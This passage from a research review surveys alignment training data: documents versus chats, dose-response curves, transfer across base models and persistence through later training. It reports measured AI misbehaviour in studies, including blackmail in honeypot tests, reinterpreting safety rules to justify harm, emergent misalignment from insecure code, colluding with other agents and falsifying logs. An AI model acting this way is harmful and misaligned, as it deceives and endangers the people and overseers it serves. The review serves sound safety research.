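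The drop in blackmail from 65% to 19%, cited at the start of this report, came from a large corpus that emphasised positive fiction. The team had added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to its earlier documents. The stories show AI characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrate the characters' thoughts, but they aren't specifically about blackmail. Depending on the experiment, adding them cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

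Thirty million tokens is about a tenth of the 300-million-token corpus, so the stories may well have more effect per token than the other documents. The team could check this by adding 30 million tokens of ordinary constitution documents instead and comparing the results. The 19% doesn't belong on the same dose-response curve as the 25%, because the mixture changed as well as the amount. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters, and say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work.

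### Documents against question-and-answer data

A developer could put the same lessons into chats and skip the document stage. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared the two formats using compassion for animals, a value that ordinary alignment training rarely addresses. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The documents resembled institutional reports and policy papers. In each pair, one AI posed as a user and asked a question that invited an uncompassionate answer, and another AI answered with compassion.

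The test has 26 questions, and a language model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on pairs. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, the gap had almost disappeared.

The doses are equal in number of examples but not in loss tokens. For the pairs, the loss covered only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens, so the pairs supplied about 0.19 million loss tokens. The documents supplied 5.12 million, 27 times as many. To equalise the loss tokens, Brazilek and Tidmarsh would have needed about 69,000 pairs or only about 90 documents. They ran neither test, so their result doesn't show whether documents are better or worse than pairs per token.

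The documents and the pairs also differed in content. The template for the documents stated that AI systems trained to be helpful and honest naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, while the pairs only showed an AI being compassionate. The documents also repeated phrases and themes more than the pairs did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge these confounds and describe the result as a comparison of two training pipelines.

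Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic matched the content more closely. For each document about the constitution, they had Claude write a question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting chats. The document-trained models were better at recalling facts about the constitution and at not inventing them. They were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to a test of behaviour. The team suspects that chats full of unfamiliar claims can teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

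So when the content was nearly equal, the format mattered mainly for knowledge. Much of the 36-point gap in the animal study therefore likely came from the amount of text and what it said. Google DeepMind also found that knowledge and behaviour can differ. Its early document-trained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

### What the documents need to contain

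Li and colleagues varied the content while keeping token counts equal in both stages. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third expanded the rules into many subrules to match the second in length. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the rules alone.

The explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the doses were equal, extra training text can't explain the differences.

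In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with stories and articles about well-behaved AIs making up about 1% of the training text. When asked to choose between two actions, the resulting model picked the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, which suggests that a much smaller dose can work if it comes late.

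OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) took documents from that study and added a control. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens describing aligned AIs, and another on the same amount describing misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which contained no safety data.

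On two-option questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order. But on most chat tests, the copy trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on misaligned documents, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. The aligned documents led to less blackmail, but the misaligned documents gave the better result on another test of concern for human well-being. On tests of agents, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

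OpenAI suggests that documents describing either aligned or misaligned behaviour may help by making AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model. A researcher who compared aligned documents only with no documents would attribute all of that benefit to the good examples. In the cheese experiment, the two sets of documents pushed the models in different directions, which is evidence that content can matter, but the experiment tested preferences and opinions, not safety.

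The lack of safety demonstrations may also explain part of OpenAI's result. Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations together worked far better than either alone, and OpenAI's models had only documents. Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when followed only by generic chats, but they discussed a specific constitution, whereas OpenAI's were mostly stories and articles about AIs in general. Repeating OpenAI's three-way comparison using constitution documents, with and without demonstrations afterwards, would help separate these explanations.

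Some documents also contain demonstrations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) replaced worked examples of certain rules with the same amount of description, and the documents helped less with those rules. A count of demonstrations that starts at the fine-tuning stage leaves out any the model has already read in the documents.

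## The same data on different base models

Most of the comparisons so far come from one or two base models. Anthropic measured its 28-fold saving in tokens on Claude Sonnet 4, and has released many newer models since. A developer who applies that result to another model could be relying on any of three claims:

- **Direction:** ethical advice lowers misbehaviour on the new model too.
- **Ranking:** advice still does better there than rehearsed honeypots.
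- **Ratio:** advice still needs only about one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

Training one more model with and without the advice data is enough to check the direction, but checking the ratio requires measuring a dose-response curve for both datasets on every model, which almost nobody has done.

### How to test each claim

To test whether a dataset reduces misbehavior, researchers can train several base models on it and count how many misbehave less than their controls. If the dataset did nothing, each model would have an even chance of improving, so five improvements out of five would happen by luck about once in 32 tries. This calculation assumes the models are independent, so five versions of Llama, which share much of their training, are weaker evidence than five models from different companies.

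A test of ranking needs several datasets on each model. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, take every pair of datasets and check whether the one that looked better in a small experiment was also better on the target model:

- share of correct choices = pairs in the same order on both models / all pairs

Guessing gets 50% of the choices right on average. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice the share of correct choices minus one, so 80% correct means a correlation of 0.6. Two datasets form one pair, so the result is either 0% or 100%. Five datasets form 10 pairs, and 25 form 300.

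The ratio claim is about a dataset-by-model interaction, meaning that the benefit of switching datasets depends on the model. If R1 and R2 are the efficiency ratios on two models, the claim is that log R1 − log R2 is zero. Researchers often measure an interaction at a single dose instead:

- interaction = (gain from A − gain from B, on model 1) − (gain from A − gain from B, on model 2)

The two measures can give different results. Suppose both datasets follow the log-logistic curve from earlier, with h = 1, a lower limit of zero and a 40% starting rate. On model 1, the D50 is 1 million tokens for A and 10 million for B. On model 2, both D50s are ten times as large. The efficiency ratio is 10 on both models at every target. But at a dose of 1 million tokens, A's rate is 16.4 percentage points lower than B's on model 1 and only 3.2 points lower on model 2. A study that tested only this dose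 would report a large interaction between dataset and model, even though A needs one-tenth as much data as B on both models.

Models also start with different rates of misbehaviour, so the target should be a fraction of each model's starting rate. A fixed target of 20% would require a cut of more than two thirds in a model that starts at 65%, but less than a tenth in one that starts at 22%.

### Ethical advice on Qwen3.6-27B

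A sweep from summer 2026 tested advice data at several doses on another company's model, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that already works as an assistant. *qwen3.6-27b-tulu-0-100-nothink-assistant_loss_only*, a model card (the description published with a model) from the non-profit group LASR Callum, lists the results. The group also shared the three trained versions on the website Hugging Face.

Each training run used about 1.5 million tokens, split between difficult advice and replay data from Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset. The second test, ODCV-Bench, measures how often an agent breaks rules in fields such as healthcare and finance.

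| Share of advice | Advice tokens | Replay tokens | Agentic misalignment | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no training) | 0 | 0 | 65.5% | 37.2% |
| 10% | 150,000 | 1.34 million | 38.7% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 300,000 | 1.19 million | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| 40% | 600,000 | 0.90 million | 19.5% | 15.4% |

Taken at face value, the results show that about 200,000 tokens of advice halve the rate of agentic misalignment. The curve then flattens, and doubling the dose from 300,000 to 600,000 tokens removes only another 5.8 points. On ODCV-Bench, violations fell from 15 to 12 out of 78 scenarios with the same doubling, but each scenario was run once, so the difference could easily be chance.

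The sweep lacks a proper control. The 0% row is the original model with no further training, so the drop from 65.5% to 38.7% combines the effect of 150,000 tokens of advice with that of 1.34 million tokens of general chats. The amount of general chat data also falls by a third between the 10% and 40% rows. If the general chats lower misalignment by themselves, they account for part of the first drop. If they raise it, part of the later decline comes from having fewer of them. The advice examples also include written reasoning, which the general chats lack, so the amount of reasoning rises with the dose.

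LASR Callum has trained a version on replay data alone but had not evaluated it when it published the card. That version does not exactly match the sweep in the table either, because its recipe computes the loss only on the assistant's turns (77.8% of the tokens), while the sweep used all tokens. A cleaner sweep would put 900,000 tokens of replay data in every run and add 0, 150,000, 300,000 or 600,000 tokens of advice, although runs with more advice would then train for more steps.

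The result still makes it likely that advice data works outside Anthropic. Misalignment halved between the lowest and highest advice doses while the total token count stayed the same, and both tests had the model act as an agent rather than give advice in a chat. The size of the effect is hard to compare with Anthropic's because Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens, five times the largest dose here, and averaged over a different mix of tests. LASR Callum's sweep contains no honeypot data, so we can't tell from it whether advice would beat honeypots on Qwen, or by how much.

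### Recipes that make new data for each model

A developer can also reuse the recipe for a dataset instead of the dataset itself. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, did this with four finished assistants: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. They started with Egida, their collection of 2,949 dangerous requests, and expanded it to 61,830 by wrapping the requests in jailbreaks.

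They gave each model the training requests, kept the ones that drew unsafe answers, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small. They then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs. Training on 2,000 examples cut the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30%. It cost about $3 for the smallest models and $20 for the largest. The test used topics and attack styles absent from the training data.

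Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that a model's size and family strongly influenced how much safer it became, and they point to pretraining choices as an explanation. The design can't fully separate the effects of the model and the data, because each model trained on different requests and unsafe answers. Training all four on one shared set of pairs, in addition to their own, would show how much of the variation comes from the models.

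The largest set of repeats on bigger models comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents invent training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied one leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, they moved from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one.

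In all ten cases, the larger model improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Four of the ten cases also changed the model family, such as from Llama to Phi for power seeking, so the gains weren't limited to models in the same family. The researchers had used scores on the same held-out benchmark to choose which method to repeat, which might make the results look somewhat better than they are. In open-ended audits, which played no part in that choice, the larger trained models did at least as well as their untrained versions.

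Most of these methods also make new data for each model. Chen and colleagues report that 74% trained the model on its own answers. The winning method for deception, for example, has the model answer questions without pressure, then trains it to give the same answers when a user pushes it to say something false. A larger model would train on different text, in its own words. The repeats are strong evidence about the direction of a recipe's effect, but they compared each method only with an untrained model, so they don't test how the methods rank against each other.

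### Repeating the document experiments

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment from the previous section on six models. They trained each one on documents about affordability, documents about pro-American values, or neither. They then fine-tuned it with or without the chats in which the assistant prefers cream cheese.

To test whether the documents changed what the models learned from the chats, Baines and colleagues calculated an interaction between the two for each value:

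- interaction = (documents and chats − chats alone) − (documents alone − neither)

A positive number means that the documents raised the value more when the chats followed. The table gives the results with 95% intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
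| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, one only just, and none lies below. The effect therefore seems real on some models but is far from reliable. Only Gemma and Granite show it for both values. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, has the largest effect for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo shows the opposite pattern. Someone who tested only one of these two models would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about which set of documents works.

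An interaction can be positive even when the chats weakened the value. OLMo expressed more pro-American views after the documents alone than after documents and chats. Its interaction is positive because the chats lowered the score more when no documents came first. Baines and colleagues find clearer evidence that documents shift a model's values whether or not the chats follow.

Some of the variation between models may come from the experiment rather than the models themselves. Each condition had one training seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The original team had not released all of its data and scoring code, so the replication is approximate.

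Baines and colleagues also retested the original study's released safety models, two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on demonstrations with reasoning traces. Adding the documents had cut misalignment from 47.9% to 3.3% on Qwen2.5 but only from 14.0% to 10.7% on Qwen3, so 7% of the misalignment remained on Qwen2.5 and 76% on Qwen3. The demonstrations alone had worked much better on Qwen3, which left less misalignment for the documents to remove.

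The benefit also varied between models when the same team wrote documents about seven invented rules for assigning ships' crews but demonstrated only five. On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rose from 19% without the documents to 53% with them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved much less, from 26% to 37%. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not respond to such documents at any dose.

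### Effects that appear only in large models

Harmful training data gives a clearer example of an effect that tests on small models can miss. In emergent misalignment, training a model to write code with hidden security flaws makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters.

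The researchers trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on 5,400 examples of secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Comparing the two copies' scores separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of training on code in general.

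The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed it on both training seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 points on one seed and 4.4 on the other, while Qwen3-235B lost 1.0 and 1.2. Three more open models showed a significant effect only on the second seed, so the study would have counted two affected open models if it had used just the first seed and five if it had used just the second.

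Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. A developer who screened this data on an 8-billion-parameter model could have concluded it was harmless and then used it to train a model that it harmed. Nobody has shown that alignment data has a similar size threshold, but the result is a good reason not to discard a dataset because it failed on one small model.

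### Ten datasets on ten models

The broadest test of whether datasets rank in the same order across models mostly measures capabilities, not safety. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 pretrained-only models from English, Chinese and Japanese projects, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they drew 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets covering general chat, code, mathematics and traditional language tasks. They trained 1,070 models in total, including variations in method and dataset size.

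The main results cover 10 of the base models and 12 benchmarks. On most of these models, the general chat datasets Alpaca and UltraChat usually improved scores, mathematics data helped with mathematics, and FLAN, a collection of traditional language tasks, lowered most scores. Models from the same family reacted similarly, and the main language of a model's pretraining made surprisingly little difference.

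Other patterns depended on the model. Some models benefited from almost every dataset, while others barely improved. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues compared these relationships between datasets with those between benchmarks, for instance whether data that raises one mathematics score also raises another. The benchmark relationships were significantly more stable across models. A developer can therefore be more confident that two tests measure related skills than that two datasets are interchangeable.

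LIMA gave no substantial advantage over Alpaca or UltraChat in this study. The original LIMA result came from a 65-billion-parameter model, and the difference in size may matter. The benchmarks may also matter, since people judged most of LIMA's original answers.

Harada and colleagues also found a possible reason for rankings to change. Datasets tended to help more when the base model could already predict their text well, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity predicted gains better than how closely a dataset's subject matched the test. But because perplexity depends on the model, answers written by Claude may be easy for a Claude model to predict and harder for a Qwen model, which would make them less effective on Qwen even if their ethical content were perfect. This fits the earlier finding that a Qwen model got worse at science questions after training on Claude's reasoning. Measuring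 the perplexity of both datasets on the new model requires no training, so it is a quick first check before relying on an old ranking.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the only one of the 12 benchmarks close to a safety measure. Dataset rankings based on blackmail or refusal rates might be more stable or less stable.

### Small models as stand-ins

Developers of pretraining data routinely compare datasets on small models because they can't afford to train a large model on each dataset. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often this works. They pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three seeds for each combination of size and dataset, which made 1,050 training runs, but stopped most of the repeat runs early.

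They ranked the datasets by the average score of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treated that ranking as correct. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models gave the right order for about 80% of pairs. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one. They also tried eight versions of fitting a trend through several small sizes and extrapolating it, which took more work, and none was more accurate for the same compute.

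An error rate of one in five is good for the compute used, but too high to settle a close comparison. Some errors come from chance, because scores from repeat runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets. Others come from real crossovers, in which one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw scaling trends cross, but found it difficult to tell real crossovers from noise.

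How well small models predicted the order of the datasets depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, tiny models predicted it using about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the developer had partly trained the large models themselves. A test works well if scores vary widely between datasets but little between repeat runs.

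Small models often score so poorly on a hard test that their accuracy contains no useful signal. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80% on two coding benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Safety researchers could try the equivalent by measuring the probability a small model assigns to a harmful action instead of counting how often it takes one. A small model might never blackmail anyone because it can't follow the emails, and a count would then show no difference between any two datasets. The probability could still differ between datasets, but nobody has shown that it predicts how those datasets would rank on a larger model.

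*DataDecide* provides evidence only about capabilities. It covers pretraining from scratch, not fine-tuning a finished assistant, and its largest model is tiny by current standards. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is about sevenfold, but a laboratory that tests alignment data on an 8-billion-parameter model may want to use it on a model many times larger.

### Whether the ratio carries over

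The best-supported finding is that alignment data tends to have the same direction of effect on different base models. Advice-style data reduced misalignment on Claude and on several Qwen models, and all ten of the automated researchers' methods worked on a larger model. The exceptions mostly involve small models or weak effects, and no study covered here found alignment data that reliably helped one model and harmed another.

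There is less evidence that rankings of datasets hold across base models. Explaining the reasons for a refusal, without a stock phrase, caused the least over-refusal on all four base models, but which of the other two styles was worse depended on the model. *DataDecide* likewise suggests, for capabilities data, that a large gap between datasets is more reliable than the order of two close ones. Nobody has published a comparison of many alignment datasets on many models that would show how often such choices are correct.

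There is almost no direct evidence on whether the ratio stays the same across base models. The nearest is the two-stage sweep, in which the saving in demonstrations ranged from about 10-fold to 60-fold across two Qwen models of the same size. With one seed per curve, these figures are too uncertain to show whether the ratio changed between models.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that the dose a model needs can vary severalfold. Among the runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came after about 1,000 to 4,600 examples. The two seeds of Qwen3-235B differed by a factor of two. The ratio between the doses of two datasets could still be stable across models, because a model that needs four times as much of one dataset might also need four times as much of the other.

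Comparing doses across different base models doesn't give an efficiency ratio. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design alignment data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on their alignment audit, while the released version scored 72%. They note that Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2 more than 1.4 million comparisons. Those datasets are about 125 and 583 times larger, but the early Opus model had already trained on some alignment data, and the three projects had different goals and tests. Chen and colleagues also warn that their result covers only ten failures.

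A direct test would not need much compute. Two datasets, three base models from different companies, four doses and three seeds require 72 training runs, plus nine controls. At about one GPU-hour per run, as in the refusal study that used the least compute, the training would take roughly 80 GPU-hours. Until someone runs this test, a developer who reads that one dataset is 28 times as efficient as another can expect the more efficient one to help and have some confidence that it will do better than the other, but would need to measure the saving again on their own model.

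## Whether the effect survives ordinary further training

After alignment fine-tuning, developers usually go on to teach the model to write code, use tools or give more helpful answers. Anthropic measured its 28-fold saving straight after fine-tuning, so the figure may not hold after this further training.

Follow-on training can erase an aligned model's lead over a control, either by making the aligned model behave worse or by improving the control's behavior until the alignment data no longer adds much. A single persistence figure combines both effects, and researchers calculate it in different ways.

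### Safety training, then helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested four finished assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

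Plaut first trained all four models for safety with DPO because they already acted unsafely as agents. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less safe with helpfulness training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. Each run used the preference pairs from half of the tasks, out of a pool of about 11,000 to 13,000 pairs. A second round of DPO rewarded only helpfulness and used pairs from a pool of similar size. Other copies of each model went through only one of the two rounds. Plaut repeated everything with three seeds, each with a different half of the tasks held out for testing. One language model scored the training data and another scored the results.

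Plaut defines persistence as:

- persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training completely undid the safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.495 after helpfulness training only, 2.46 after safety training only and 2.39 after both. The persistence is therefore (2.39 − 1.495) / (2.46 − 1.495), or 0.93.

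The table gives the results with 95% intervals. The two settings differ in β, and a lower β lets DPO move the model further from its starting point.

| Model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.00) |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.83) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.90) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.03) | 1.05 (0.81 to 1.38) |
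| Average | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.84 (0.76 to 0.94) |

Qwen's persistence of 1.05 would mean that helpfulness training made the model slightly safer, but the interval is wide enough for this to be noise. The interval is the widest in the table because Qwen's denominator is only 0.435, less than half of Llama's, so an error of 0.1 in the final safety score changes Qwen's persistence by 0.23 and Llama's by only 0.10.

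The ratio is useless when its denominator is close to zero. Plaut also measured the reverse, how much of a helpfulness gain survives later safety training. In a repeat with more trainable weights, Qwen's value was −1.32, with an interval from −10.40 to −0.24, probably because the safety-only and helpfulness-only models were almost equally helpful, which made the denominator very small.

The 84% average is encouraging, but the helpfulness training was a mild test. Averaged over the four models, Plaut's scores at β = 0.05 show helpfulness unchanged at 2.2 out of 3 after helpfulness training alone. Safety training lowered it to about 1.5, and the helpfulness training that followed raised it only to 1.6. Training that barely improves the skill it targets may not change much else either. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, but doesn't rule it out.

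The loss of helpfulness from safety training also persisted. After both rounds of training, the models scored 1.6 for helpfulness, much lower than the 2.2 scored by models with only helpfulness training. A model can score 3 for both safety and helpfulness by gathering information before acting. The training data included examples that did well on both, but none of the trained models learned this approach.

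### What the same training does to an untreated model

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured relapse, the share of a gain that later training removes. They studied models that abandon a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They took Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already trained as assistants, and trained them to give the same answer with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned both the treated models and the untreated originals for 125 steps on harmless instruction data.

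The untreated Gemma followed wrong hints on 49.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer. One treatment, which makes the model's internal activity similar with and without the hint, cut this to 24.1%. After both models were fine-tuned in the same way, the gap between them grew slightly, from 24.9 to 25.9 points. The treated model's rate rose 8.9 points to 33.0%, an increase equal to 36% of the original reduction, while the untreated model's rate rose 9.9 points to 58.9%.

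The table gives the relapse for all four treatments, before and after subtracting the untreated model's rise.

| Treatment | Gemma | Gemma, after subtraction | Llama | Llama, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the model's own answers without the hint | 19% | −8% | 67% | −7% |
| Match internal activity | 36% | −4% | 62% | 16% |
| Match attention patterns | 45% | 3% | 54% | 3% |
| Match answer rates, by reinforcement learning | 27% | 2% | 29% | 1% |

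On Gemma, every value after subtraction is within the variation between seeds. The largest value on Llama is 16%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 35%. Most of the apparent relapse therefore came from the fine-tuning making all the models more suggestible.

One reason for caution is that Gupta and colleagues had not planned the subtraction in advance. They also fine-tuned each untreated model only once, so an unusual run would shift all four adjusted values for that model. The first treatment's training mix included instruction data from the same file as the follow-on data, which may have made that treatment look more durable.

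The gains were less durable on kinds of hint that the treatments hadn't covered, such as a misleading fact or a wrong worked example. On these hints, the gain from matching internal activity fell by 42% on Gemma even after subtraction, and the gain from matching attention patterns fell by 50%. These gains were smaller to begin with, so the percentages are less certain. Still, a developer who measures persistence only on the trained behaviour could miss a loss elsewhere.

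Subtracting percentage points can also hide an important change. Reinforcement learning cut the treated Llama's blackmail rate to 4.2%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 19.2%. The untreated Llama's rate went from 55.5% to 69.9%. Both rose by about 15 points, so the adjusted relapse is close to zero. But the treated model's rate more than quadrupled, while the untreated model's grew by about a quarter. For behavior as serious as blackmail, a developer would probably care more about the fourfold increase than the adjusted figure.

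### Four formulas, two rankings

To compare the formulas in the same notation, let U0 and U1 be the untreated model's scores before and after the follow-on training, and T0 and T1 the treated model's. The last two columns apply each formula to the Gemma example above and to Plaut's Llama example, in which the untreated model scored 1.195 for safety before any further training.

| Measure | Formula | Gemma, hints | Llama, agent safety |
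|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | (T1 − T0) / (U0 − T0) | 36% | 6% |
| Relapse after subtraction | [(T1 − T0) − (U1 − U0)] / (U0 − T0) | −4% | 29% |
| Share of the gap that remains | (U1 − T1) / (U0 − T0) | 104% | 71% |
| Plaut's persistence | (U1 − T1) / (U1 − T0) | 74% | 93% |

The coding example at the start of this report uses the third measure, which always equals one minus the second. The third measure also equals Plaut's if the follow-on training leaves the untreated model unchanged.

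The safety gain lasted better on Llama by Plaut's formula, but better on Gemma by the share of the gap between treated and untreated models that remained. The treated Llama lost very little safety, but helpfulness training unexpectedly made the untreated Llama safer, so the safety data added less than before. The remaining share of the gap averages about 74% across Plaut's four models at β = 0.05, compared with 84% by Plaut's formula.

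Plaut did not use the untreated starting model as a baseline because its scores reflect its original developers' choices. That is reasonable for studying how two training stages interact. But a developer deciding whether the alignment data was worth using needs to know what share of the gap between the treated and untreated models remains after further training, because that measures what the data still adds. Publishing both models' scores from before and after further training lets readers calculate either measure.

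### Documents before ordinary post-training

When the alignment data consists of documents, nearly all the training that turns the model into an assistant comes afterward. Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models trained with and without documents about well-behaved AIs. It consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations, then about 260,000 preference pairs. The conversations included more than 100,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse and toxic requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

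Before post-training, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the control model, which was not, chose it 45% of the time. After post-training, with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%, so about 68% of the original gap remained. The gap shrank because post-training improved the control, while the model trained on the documents barely changed. Plaut's formula would give a persistence of almost 100%.

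The instructions in the test also affect the result. With no instructions about the assistant's character, the final rates were 13% and 35%, and 61% of the gap remained. With the single line "You are an AI assistant", they were 12% and 41%, and 81% remained. The second comparison is probably the fairest because its wording is closest to that of the test before post-training.

Post-training also changed which way of adding the documents looked best:

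| When the model read the documents | Document tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| A short extra stage at the end | 500 million | 0.9% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the short extra stage looked ten times better than spreading documents throughout training. After post-training, the two performed equally well, though the extra stage used one-eleventh of the document tokens. The extra stage still appears more efficient, but a developer who tested only before post-training would have greatly overestimated the benefit of adding documents late.

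Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed close to its post-training level. None of this data encouraged bad behaviour, and fine-tuning on data that contradicts the alignment training would be a much harsher test.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the study has one run per condition, so it can't show how much the results vary by random seed. All the tests were two-option questions, which are much simpler than the situations an agent faces.

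### Documents before reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested agents as well. They prepared four snapshots, or saved versions, of a Haiku-class model:

1. Fine-tuning on general chats and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses.
2. Documents about Claude's constitution, then the same fine-tuning.
3. The documents, then high-quality fine-tuning data about avoiding harm.
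4. The documents, then high-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs.

All four snapshots then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The snapshots that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout on the agentic misalignment test, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment. They also stayed ahead on a measure of actively admirable behaviour, which is harder to improve just by learning to refuse.

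Comparing the first two snapshots isolates the effect of the documents. The other two also differ in their fine-tuning data. Because no snapshot has the high-quality fine-tuning without the documents, the experiment can't show how well the effect of that fine-tuning would have lasted on its own.

The reinforcement learning also pushed in the same direction as the alignment data. Kutasov and colleagues chose these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment, which gave the first snapshot a good chance to catch up. It didn't, which is strong evidence that the documents added something this training couldn't easily provide. It is weaker evidence that the effect would last through months of reinforcement learning on coding, which might gradually remove it.

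OpenAI's experiment came closer to that second case, because its further training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety data. After this training, documents about aligned AIs had a consistent advantage over documents about misaligned AIs only on the two-option questions.

That advantage was smaller than in Tice and colleagues' study, and even smaller on questions with no matching documents. The models' ranking varied across individual agent tests. The model trained on aligned documents did best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved checking a long document. Every model improved on nearly all the chat tests during reinforcement learning, which affected the scores more than the choice of documents did.

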